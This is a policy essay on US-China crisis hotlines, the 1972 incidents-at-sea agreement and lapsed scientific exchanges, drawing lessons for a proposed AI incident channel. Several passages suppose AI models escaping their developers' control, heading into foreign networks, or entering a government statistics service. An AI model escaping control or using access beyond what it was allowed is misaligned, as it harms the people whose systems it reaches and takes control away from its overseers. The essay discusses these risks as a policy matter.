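### Why Beijing does not pick up

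China's defence ministry described the cancellations of August 2022 as a "necessary warning" to Washington and Taiwan, according to China Daily. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, complained to senators that Beijing opened and shut channels to show its pleasure or displeasure. Beijing had also suspended contacts during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, after the Belgrade embassy bombing, and after the Hainan collision, according to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Cutting off talks is an attractive penalty because it is public, requires little sacrifice and is easy to undo. It also hurts more if the other government has said how much it values the channel, as American officials often do.

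Quieter contacts are less useful to cancel. Freeman and McFarland point to the regular talks that American and Chinese officials held from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, although the two governments did not recognise each other. Those talks may often have been little more than shouting matches, but they continued through years in which Washington threatened China with nuclear weapons. An AI dialogue that two presidents announce at a summit gets more attention and staff than those talks did, but it is also much more useful to anyone looking for something to cancel.

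Answering a call also carries a political risk for Beijing. RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, observes that taking a call during a crisis could look like giving in too early, especially if Beijing blames Washington for the crisis. In May 1999, American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. When President Clinton called to explain, Jiang refused to speak to him for several days.

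Beijing's broader objection is that crisis lines make it safer for the United States to do things China wants stopped, such as flying surveillance missions. Freeman and McFarland sum this up as "seatbelts for speeders". After the 2001 collision, Tang and Jiang demanded an end to the flights. Armitage said they would certainly continue, and they resumed almost as soon as the crew was home. If the two sides had settled the collision in one phone call, China would have gained nothing for the loss of its pilot.

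Washington replies that the flights are legal and that Chinese pilots made them dangerous. Armitage said that Chinese fighters had repeatedly passed within 20 feet of American aircraft, and sometimes within ten, and that China also flew reconnaissance in international airspace. The "speeders" argument assumes that only one side takes risks, but both sides took risks over Hainan. Decades of unanswered calls have not stopped the flights either. The argument is still serious, and Chinese officials could easily adapt it to AI. They might think that a line for reporting escaped models would make it easier for American companies to keep building models that escape.

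Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Moscow could be open with Washington because the two were militarily balanced, while China is weaker and gives away more by being frank. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes secrecy and the ability to retaliate over reassurance. These concerns could matter more for AI than for ships, because any useful account of an incident would reveal something about how the model works or who was using it.

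Chinese staff may also stay silent because they have no authority to speak, and a duty officer probably faces no penalty for promising to check with the leadership. The commander who held the American crew on Hainan had the same incentive to wait. Practice calls cannot solve this, since American test calls to Beijing went through.

### Disputes over who should answer

In 2018 Washington sanctioned a Chinese general, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian weapons. It left the sanctions in place when he became defence minister in March 2023, according to Newsday. That June, Li refused to meet formally with his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, at a conference in Singapore. Beijing argued that a government could not punish a minister and also expect him to meet as an equal. The Pentagon replied that the sanctions did not prevent official talks. Beijing removed Li from office that October, three weeks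 before the summit that restored military contacts. His departure removed one obstacle, but the coming summit probably mattered more.

Washington could easily create the same problem in AI, because it has put sanctions and export restrictions on many Chinese technology organisations. If Beijing chose a contact point from one of these organisations, American officials would have to decide in advance whether they could take the call.

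### Calls that nobody reports

Beijing refused or failed to answer in six known cases, in 1999, 2001, 2009, 2016 (when China seized an American underwater drone and its ship ignored radio messages), 2022 and 2023. The main known success is General Milley's reassurance to his Chinese counterpart in 2020. These are probably not all the calls, so the full record may be less dismal than these cases suggest.

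A government can benefit from publicising a refused call, and the Pentagon announced within days that China had refused its call about the balloon. Both governments have less reason to publicise a successful call, since Beijing gains little by admitting that it answered and Washington may want to call again. Milley's call became public nearly a year later, in a book by two journalists. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* gives a similar example from Russia. In February 2023 the White House told the Kremlin about President Biden's secret trip to Kyiv hours before he left, and the public learned of the message only afterwards. If five other successful calls between Washington and Beijing had stayed secret, successes and failures would be equal in number.

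This bias affects the revival times less, because governments usually announce when formal talks resume. Some of the silences may still have been shorter than they look, because of secret contact.

Beijing took Milley's call when it feared an American attack and refused Austin's when it felt wronged. If that pattern holds for AI, there is a fair chance Beijing would answer a warning that an American model has escaped and is heading for Chinese networks, because it would want to know more. It would be much less likely to answer an American call asking whether a Chinese laboratory has lost control of a model, because that would sound like an accusation.

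### The September 2026 memorandum

Before Xi's state visit to Washington, officials were discussing how to improve military communication, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Beijing's summary in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The summary lists the new AI channel among the eight main results and the military memorandum below them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

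Washington and Beijing have signed many agreements on communication and military conduct. Besides the presidential link and the defence hotline, Freeman and McFarland list two memoranda from 2014 on military activities and rules of behaviour, a video connection added in 2015, a cybercrime hotline from 2016 and a crisis communications working group from 2020. In November 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels. Freeman and McFarland think Beijing values negotiating such agreements as a way to repair relations after a crisis, and that Washington has mistaken this for a willingness to use them during the next one.

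Even so, the negotiations have some value because they renew contact between the two militaries and give their officers a reason to meet. Whether the new memorandum does more will depend on its terms. The 2008 hotline agreement allows 48 hours for a response, which would have been too slow for every message in the Six-Day War. A shorter deadline and a named officer with standing permission to confirm receipt would be real changes.

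## What kept incident-prevention agreements working

Incident-prevention agreements can keep working when a government refuses calls, because it may still follow rules it accepted earlier. The agreements set out how rival ships and aircraft should behave when they meet and which signals to use, so a captain can act without waiting for a reply from the other capital. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first, on incidents at sea, in May 1972. It stayed in use through years when their armed forces had no other direct contact.

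### Dangerous encounters in the 1960s

For most of the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping between ships, and mock attacks. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was keeping them away from an American carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea during a close pass at another carrier, the USS Essex, and the bomber's whole crew died. Michishita, Swartz and Winkler, in *Lessons of the Cold War in the Pacific*, recount that the Essex quickly reported the crash and Washington told Moscow that American forces had not shot the plane down.

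That crash ended quietly because the capitals had time to talk, but a misunderstanding between two crews can play out faster. Alexander Klimburg gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis in his half of Bahney, Reiber and colleagues' *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (2021). An American destroyer dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, but the submarine's crew did not recognise them as a signal. By Klimburg's account, the captain later ordered his men to fire a nuclear torpedo, and somebody rescinded the order at the last moment. A signal that both crews knew might have helped where a hotline between the capitals hardly would have.

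Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, the same month a British carrier struck a Soviet destroyer. The negotiations took two nine-day sessions, in October 1971 and May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs discussing a practical matter away from politics. One of the Americans had served on the Essex and had been assigned to return the body of a dead airman, whose father was his Soviet counterpart at the talks.

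The Soviets took about 31 months to answer, while the negotiations took 18 days. Bahney and his co-authors attribute the wait to politics, since the Soviets answered only once relations had started to improve. Naval officers could draft the rules quickly but did not control when the work started.

### The rules and the signals

The agreement is three pages long. Ships must stay well clear of the other side's ships, and a ship shadowing another must avoid "embarrassing" it, which to sailors means forcing it to take evasive action. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, or shine searchlights at a passing ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger shipping or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock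 attacks to civilian ships.

The agreement required both navies to follow the existing international regulations for preventing collisions and to use the International Code of Signals, so the negotiators did not have to invent a vocabulary. A captain can follow these rules without asking permission, and the other ship's crew can usually see at once if he breaks them.

When a crew thought the other side had broken a rule, its navy complained to the other navy through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy. Delegations from the two navies also met once a year to review the incidents. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, described in 1983 how this changed behaviour. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the Americans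 changed their procedure. The Americans also admitted that one of their helicopter pilots had flown too close to the Soviet carrier Minsk.

The officers at the table could make such changes because they belonged to the organisations that operated the ships. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) counts this among the reasons the agreement succeeded. Officers rather than career diplomats managed the agreement, and some of those officers might later have to enforce it.

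### Fewer incidents

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, but he takes the figures from another author and does not say what counted as an incident. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler, mentions a list of some 250 adversarial encounters. The book covers seven decades, so the two must be counting very different things. Crews also did not report every incident. Winkler was on an ammunition ship in the Mediterranean when a Soviet destroyer pointed a gun at it, a plain violation of the agreement. He did not report it because he reckoned that the destroyer would not survive the explosion if it fired.

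Even if incidents fell that steeply, the agreement cannot explain all of the decline. Relations were better in the early 1970s, and Soviet captains, many of them young when Moscow first sent its new fleet onto the oceans, were gaining experience. Two later pieces of evidence that the agreement helped are harder to explain away. During the 1973 Middle East war, when Brezhnev and Nixon were exchanging angry messages, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. And in 1985, when relations were poor and both navies were much larger, Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

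### Afghanistan, flight 007 and Major Nicholson

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave Washington a reason to call off the next review of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement. In April 1980 the landing ship USS Harlan County went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy accused Soviet crews of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes the resulting argument in the Pentagon. The head of the navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May, by 90 days. The US delegation went after a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that a delay would let Moscow claim Washington had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. Cifrino also pointed out that the review was the place to raise the eight alleged violations.

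Cifrino's second point may explain much of why the reviews lasted. A review of complaints, unlike a dialogue meant to show goodwill, is most useful to the side with a grievance, so that side loses its chance to be heard if it stays away.

The Americans showed their displeasure in smaller ways, such as refusing the lavish outings beyond Moscow that usually went with the meetings. Their annoyed hosts kept saying that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet officers who came in 1979 had toured New York and Newport, but the 1981 delegation was taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks themselves remained cordial.

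In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing everyone on board. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, calls the navy agreement the only direct contact left between the U.S. and Soviet militaries as relations soured in those years. Officers also used their meetings to raise other matters. Winkler finds that, with small exceptions, ships and aircraft on both sides continued to behave correctly.

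The review broke down in 1985 over hospitality. That March a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger protested by canceling the social events at the review, which was due in Washington that spring or early summer. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, he did so against the navy's wishes and without consulting the secretary of state. The Soviets then refused to come. Pedrozo suggests they may have cared so much about the social events because the agreement gave the Soviet navy a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army did not have, and raised the navy's standing at home. The interruption was probably short, because Winkler describes the officers as meeting annually through the 1980s. The rules stayed in force in the meantime, and captains could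 follow them without a meeting.

The rules did not help where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea to challenge a Soviet territorial claim, and two Soviet warships rammed them. The agreement applied to the high seas, and the Soviet government did not regard these waters as high seas.

On 12 June 1989 the two governments signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (published by the United Nations in 1990), which covered their armed forces as a whole. Each side agreed to prevent four things: straying into the other's territory, using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other's forces in designated "special caution areas", and harmfully interfering with the other's command networks. The provision on command networks is the closest any of these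 agreements came to regulating computers.

### The reviews after 2014 and 2022

Russia inherited the 1972 agreement. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Navy stopped regular contact with the Russian navy but kept the annual review. The two navies met in Moscow in June 2016, according to US European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and again in each of the next three years. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, then met on 25 May 2021, according to the US Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). That was still the latest meeting when Anthony, Su and Saalman surveyed these agreements in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023), a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The navies are not known to have met for a review since.

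The rules still formally apply although the meetings have stopped, since neither government has renounced the agreement. How well crews follow them is less clear. Russian aircraft and ships were already making aggressive passes at American warships in 2016, weeks after a review, so the meetings alone did not ensure good behaviour. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, which gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) describes as a direct line between the American commander in Europe and the chief of the Russian General Staff. This dialogue does not give naval officers a regular occasion to discuss the previous year's near misses.

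Incident-prevention agreements depend heavily on whether each side expects the other to comply, as a dispute in the Baltic shows. In mid-September 2026 a Russian warship fired signal flares at a Danish military helicopter. Moscow repeated an earlier offer of an incidents agreement, and the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that such agreements had long been in force with many NATO countries (twelve, by Anthony and colleagues' count). Denmark refused. B.T.'s *Rusland opfordrer Danmark til at indgå sikkerhedsaftale* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, who said that Russia was deliberately breaking rules that already bound it, so further agreements would not solve the problem. He has a point about deliberate harassment, because the 1972 agreement stopped some of it, but only when both navies wanted the encounters to calm down.

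### Meetings without rules

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 1998, required their militaries to meet and talk about safety. Unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, it contained no signals and few rules of conduct. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes it as little more than an agreement to talk about talking. Winkler says neither government wanted a copy of the 1972 agreement because it would have implied a Cold War between them.

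When American and Chinese planes collided off Hainan in April 2001, the 1998 agreement set no minimum distance between aircraft and provided no fast way to complain. The two militaries held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September, more than five months later, and a working group met in Beijing in December. In the Harlan County case, American complaints reached the Soviet attaché within weeks, and the two navies discussed them face to face about a month after the first incident.

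Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 negotiations, doubts that better rules would have helped. The Americans and Soviets both wanted freedom to sail and fly anywhere outside territorial waters, but he thinks the American and Chinese views of the law cannot be reconciled. Beijing objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, regardless of how the crews behave. The Black Sea ramming supports his view. He also argued in 2012 that China's navy did not deserve to be treated as an equal. That argument is less persuasive now that China operates aircraft carriers.

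The United States and China have since added rules. In 2014 China accepted a code of signals that Pacific navies had worked out for unplanned encounters, and that November the two governments agreed on rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft. Winkler said in 2016 that the US Navy had used the signals with Chinese ships and that they worked. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings, though its list of cancellations did not mention the 2014 rules. Four months later a Chinese fighter came within about 20 feet of an American plane. Pilots had also flown dangerously before the cancellation, so the pass does not prove that the rules weakened without the meetings.

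The meetings are regular again. Chinese and US officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how crews had applied the 2014 rules over the year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. The 1998 arrangement now has most of the parts of the 1972 agreement, though its rules for crews were not added until 2014.

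### Standing rules and live conversation

The rules and the hotline solved different problems. A captain who sees an agreed flag can turn his ship straight away, whereas even the fastest dated exchange on the hotline took 27 minutes. Rules also keep working when leaders stop speaking, because following them is not a concession to anyone. But they cover only situations that somebody foresaw. When Israel attacked the USS Liberty in 1967, Johnson had to write to Kosygin to explain why American aircraft were taking off, because no agreed signal could have conveyed the reason.

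The agreement's narrow scope protected it. The delegates did not discuss the size of either fleet or what it was doing near the other's coast, so neither side could win or lose much at a review. Lack of publicity also helped, because the Americans could admit the helicopter pilot's mistake without it appearing in the newspapers. Winkler doubts this would be possible now. If a destroyer pointed its gun at an ammunition ship today, he says, a sailor would post a photograph before the navies had reported the incident to their capitals. In June 2021 a British destroyer sailed close to Crimea with journalists aboard, and Russian ships and aircraft confronted it. Britain and Russia had an incidents agreement that allowed for confidential talks, but the confrontation was already public.

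### What an AI agreement could regulate

Few of these conditions hold for AI. Bahney and his co-authors argue against copying the 1972 agreement for cyberspace, and most of their reasons also apply to AI. Every computer network is on some state's territory and belongs to someone, so there is no equivalent of the high seas, where two countries have an equal right to operate. Hacking teams that encounter each other on a network are also not in physical danger, as ships' crews are when their ships come too close. They also note that confidence-building measures were easier to apply to things both sides could see.

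Klimburg replies that all domains differ, and that one should look for what they share. He finds cyber versions of several of the 1972 articles. He thinks defining a cyber weapon would be hopeless, so the rules should refer to effects, such as interference with a civilian service. The table gives some of his versions and extends them to AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on networks by themselves. The last column is speculative, and nobody has negotiated any of it.

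| 1972 rule | Klimburg's cyber version | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| No mock attacks | No planting of files in a power grid that are useful only for an attack | No rehearsing of attacks by AI agents on live foreign networks |
| No searchlights on a ship's bridge | No excessive scanning of networks | A limit on how heavily agents may load foreign public services |
| No forcing a watched ship to take evasive action | No spying so disruptive that the victim has to disconnect | No agent activity that makes an operator shut down an essential service |
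| Notice of dangerous activity | – | Notice of tests that could spill out of the laboratory |
| Signals from a shared code | – | A label naming an agent's operator and a contact |

The largest gap is the shared code. The navies borrowed one that merchant ships already used, but AI developers have none that works across both countries. Even a small one would be useful. Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot steer shows two red lights, one above the other, so that other ships know to keep away. An AI company could similarly send a standard notice that one of its systems is no longer under its control, with the system's name and the networks it was last seen on. If the two governments had agreed on the notice in advance, a company could send it without waiting for a minister to approve it. However, a company would have less reason to send the notice than a captain has to switch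 on the lights, because the lights help the captain avoid a collision, while the company might expect lawsuits and a fall in its share price.

Most advanced AI systems belong to private companies, which creates a problem the navies also faced. Pedrozo found that ships and aircraft from civilian agencies, not the navy, carried out most Chinese harassment of American vessels between 2005 and 2009, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound them. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that an American surveillance ship was towing. Governments can make the collision rules binding on every ship that flies their flag. Washington would have to pass a law to bind AI companies in the same way, since CAISI cannot give them orders. American officials at an annual AI review could therefore listen to a Chinese complaint about a company's agents but, unlike Lehman's officers, could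 not promise that the behaviour would stop.

Some rules, such as the one in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, would also be impossible to check. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, November 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russia was discussing a mutual commitment with China and the United States to limit AI in nuclear arsenals. These rules don't depend on a phone call, and they may influence how each military designs its systems. But while an officer on a ship can see a gun swing towards him, no foreign officer can see whether a person approved a launch order. If one side broke such a rule, the other would have no evidence to bring to a review.

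Publicity might be less of an obstacle for AI than for navies. Companies already publish accounts of some of their own incidents, including OpenAI's entry into the Australian Medicare statistics service. Such reports would give reviewers a description of the incident from the side that caused it, which the two navies lacked. But they would also make it harder for a government to admit privately to more than the company had said.

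The simplest place to start is probably with AI agents that governments run themselves, because each government can give orders to its own agencies and answer for them. Two delegations could agree on labels and forbidden targets for those agents, then meet every few months, since yearly reviews would be too slow for AI. Britain and Russia took until 2021 to update the safe distances in their 1986 agreement for modern weapons. An agreement limited to government agents would not have covered the Medicare case, in which the model belonged to a company.

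## What happened when scientific exchanges lapsed

The yearly naval reviews kept American and Soviet officers in touch through most of the 1980s. Scientific exchanges were less protected, because both governments tended to treat them as a favour they could withdraw. The United States cut many of them after 1979 and wanted them back a few years later. Like scientific exchanges, an AI channel needs people who can judge the other side's technical claims, so these lapses are a closer comparison than the naval reviews.

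### The cuts after Afghanistan

Regular exchanges began in 1959 with an agreement between the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By the mid-1970s each side was sending researchers for 167 person-months a year, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). At summits between 1972 and 1974, the two governments also signed eleven agreements, on subjects from space to artificial hearts.

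After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington cut funding for scientific exchanges with Moscow. It let three agreements expire in 1982 as a penalty for martial law in Poland. In 1983 it broke off talks on renewing a fourth after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. By about early 1984, activity under the remaining agreements had fallen below 20 per cent of its 1979 level, according to a White House file in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*.

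The cuts were uneven across fields. American participation in atomic energy exchanges in 1982 was 75 per cent of its 1979 level. The figure was 54 per cent for health, 45 for the environment, 21 for agriculture, 5 for ocean studies and zero for energy. Atomic energy exchanges included long joint experiments in particle physics, and both sides have a reason to continue an experiment they have already started.

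Washington kept most of the agreements in force so that cooperation could expand again if relations improved. Officials who reviewed the policy, in a document in the Reagan Library file, thought it had preserved only the framework. A ban on high-level contacts had left the environmental agreement without an American co-chairman, and the Environmental Protection Agency struggled to arrange even routine business. Existing projects continued, but nobody was starting new ones. A joint Antarctic cruise saved the US ocean agency about $1.25 million in 1982, but the following year the ocean agreement produced only a few routine visits. Keeping an agreement in force saves the time needed to negotiate another, but it does not keep people working on the subject.

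Some projects outlasted their agreements. American instruments flew on a Soviet biological satellite in December 1983, 19 months after the space agreement expired. That was the last joint project. In 1985 Washington expressed interest in a new space agreement, but Moscow refused, objecting to American research on missile defence. The two sides resumed talks in September 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Meet on Space Cooperation*.

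### What the two academies kept

In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. The following month the US academy suspended joint seminars, workshops and new projects with its Soviet counterpart for six months, and kept extending the suspension until 1985.

The academy let scientists decide by conscience whether to make individual visits. John Imbrie, who was leading a group of climate historians invited to a symposium in Siberia that summer, asked his colleagues whether they should go. The State Department unofficially offered them a way out of attending, but four went anyway (Doel 2025, *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*). Individual visits did fall, to 50 person-months a year in each direction by the early 1980s, but the National Research Council attributes the decline to budget cuts at the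 National Science Foundation.

The academy also exempted arms control and opened a new channel on it during the freeze. Specialists from the two academies held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and began regular closed talks in January 1982. They had met 30 times by 2004.

Moscow seems to have been ready to restore the rest fairly soon. In December 1980 the Communist Party's Secretariat had preliminary talks between the academies on its agenda, according to the minutes in the CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980). The American academy held out for more than four more years. By 1985 its council had concluded that its contacts were too weak to give it any hope of influencing the Soviet academy on behalf of persecuted scientists, which had been the purpose of the protest, and it restored the full programme while Sakharov was still in Gorky.

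The academies signed a new agreement in 1986, and many joint activities were under way within months, according to the National Research Council's *Perestroika and Expansion of Scientific Cooperation*. The quality of the exchanges took longer to recover. At a 1987 meeting in Moscow on economic reform, there was confusion over whom to invite, and the Soviets brought engineers to discuss macroeconomics. The next meeting had better-matched delegations. The American chairmen and academy staff rated nine of ten scientific workshops held between 1987 and 1989 as at least partly successful.

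The tenth, on vaccines, disappointed the Americans, who thought the Soviet work was poor. A few years later they learned that Moscow had excluded Biopreparat, a large, secret network of biological institutes that worked for the military and employed the people with the relevant skills. An AI dialogue could have the same problem if the laboratory with the most advanced model belonged to an army or an intelligence service, and regular meetings might not reveal that the laboratory had been left out.

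### Six weeks to Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy agreed to set up three earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site, to show that scientists could verify a ban on nuclear tests. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that an American team set up the first station near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan six weeks later, on 9 July. Moscow had never before allowed such measurements on its soil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*. Twelve days after it was set up, the station recorded an earthquake 626 kilometres away.

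The team saved time by starting with portable instruments. Soviet builders did not finish the permanent stations until November, and the Americans planned to install the equipment in January, with sensors in boreholes up to 100 metres deep. Private foundations paid, so nobody had to wait for Congress. American and Soviet seismologists had also kept working together under the environmental agreement, which Washington had left in force, and Doel's article includes a photograph of some of them together in Moscow in 1982. That probably made it easier to assemble a team, though the records do not show how many of the same people went to Kazakhstan.

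The Soviet leadership approved the project just as quickly. It gave its formal endorsement on 9 July, the day the station opened, and told the foreign ministry to inform Washington, according to *On building seismic stations* (1986). The Academy's vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, had helped to arrange the project and presumably knew that approval was coming.

Work on the American side went more slowly. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada and California only if they also attended an American nuclear test and watched a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring device. They declined, so when they arrived in November to help choose the sites, they could not visit them, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The American stations were not due to start until the following March or April.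 The six weeks therefore show how fast scientists can move when the host government wants them there, and the Nevada case gives some idea of the delay when it does not.

### Measuring each other's bombs

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it because the two governments disagreed about how to check an explosion's size. In 1987 they sent scientists from their weapons laboratories to help the diplomats in Geneva. The scientists proposed that each side measure one test in each country with its own instruments and compare the results. The governments announced the plan that December and exploded the first device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, just over eight months later. The second test followed in Kazakhstan in September, and the treaty was ratified in 1990.

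According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before, and they had to settle practical questions that no treaty text covered. At the Soviet site, for example, the hosts let the Americans use their own rig to drill the hole as precisely as they wanted, the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the measurements. Participants often say this, and here the relationships did grow into 25 years of cooperation on securing Russian nuclear material.

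The experiment is good evidence that serious technical work does not require long-standing contacts. Two groups of strangers from the most secretive institutions in their countries did such work together in under a year, because their leaders wanted them to and they had a definite task. But the two sides also chose the date and already knew how to measure an explosion. In an AI incident, the two teams would have to agree on what to measure while the incident was going on.

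### Laboratory contacts that did not return

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began a formal exchange on arms control and the protection of nuclear material in 1994. Both sides learned things they could not have read in each other's papers. For example, Nancy Hayden, a Sandia National Laboratories expert who took part, recalls in the Pulitzer Center's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017) that the Chinese recoiled when Americans asked for "transparency". The word reminded them of the Cultural Revolution, when people had to write confessions and inform on their families.

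In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets and partly blaming the US-China technical exchange programme. All contact under the programme stopped. Busch (2002) notes in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* that the programme had been cleared of any part in the espionage, yet three years later nobody had authorised its return. A US laboratory paper, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, argues that elaborate controls had governed the meetings from the start. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, with 59 offences, then dropped 58 after he had spent nine months in solitary confinement.

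Hu Side, who ran the Chinese weapons laboratory, wanted an American apology before the exchange could resume, and the US government would not give one. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang, a nuclear policy expert at Harvard, was still proposing to restart it with less sensitive topics. Civilian contacts resumed. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the two countries shared an interest in keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, and their scientists spent a decade working out how to convert a research reactor in Ghana to safer fuel, finishing in 2017. By then, 18 years after the 1999 report, scientists from the Chinese weapons laboratory had still not joined the official work.

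The US-Soviet exchanges lapsed over disputes about Afghanistan, Poland and Sakharov, so they could return once those disputes eased or Washington tired of the protest. The US-China laboratory exchange lapsed because Congress accused it of leaking secrets. Even if relations had improved, any American official who reopened the programme would have had to defend it against that accusation. American officials now accuse Chinese companies of copying the abilities of US models, and an AI dialogue could become just as hard to revive if someone blamed it for helping those companies.

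Critics of exchanges can cite some real cases. The Heritage Foundation described a Soviet specialist who studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan under a consultant to the US Navy, then went home and continued working on such weapons. In 1982 a panel of the US academy agreed that the Soviets had sometimes misused the exchanges, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant part of the technology Moscow was acquiring. The risk varies with the subject, and sharing an account of how an AI model escaped may be closer in risk to sharing explosives research than to sharing particle physics.

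American and Russian laboratories had a much longer record of working together, but their exchanges lapsed too. After the crisis over Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their nuclear weapons scientists. In December Russia ended most of the joint work on securing its nuclear stockpile, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thought that about two years into the break the skilled people and the goodwill were still there, and that agreements already signed provided the legal basis to resume (Hecker 2023, *Epilogue*). By his account, Washington wanted to cooperate on security but not on science, Moscow wanted the reverse, and each regarded what the other wanted as a concession.

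The exchanges then lost their legal basis. Hecker (2016) reported that in late 2016 Moscow suspended or ended three nuclear agreements, including one from 2013 on nuclear and energy research. Doel attributes the productive 1980s to two decades of earlier work on procedures and trust. That is plausible, but by 2014 the Russian and American laboratories had 25 years of such work behind them, and it made no difference because neither government wanted to use it. Yet the United States and Russia worked closely on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while their weapons laboratories were out of contact. Governments can evidently cooperate on a technical subject without laboratory exchanges if they have other experts to rely on.

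| Contact | Lapsed | Immediate cause | Returned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet academy workshops | February 1980 | Sakharov's exile | 1985 decision, 1986 agreement | 5 to 6 years |
| US-Soviet space cooperation | May 1982 | Martial law in Poland | Talks in September 1986 | 4 years |
| US-China weapons laboratories | 1999 | Accusations of spying | Not by 2017 | At least 18 years |
| US-Russian weapons laboratories | February 2014 | Ukraine | No known return | Over 12 years |
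| US-China science agreement | August 2024 | Disputed terms | December 2024 | 108 days |

### Beijing, January 2020

The Covid-19 outbreak tested a channel that the United States had reduced but not closed. In March 2020 Reuters reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017. Among those who left was Linda Quick, an American who trained the Chinese epidemiologists sent to investigate outbreaks. She worked inside China's own disease control agency until July 2019, and the CDC did not replace her.

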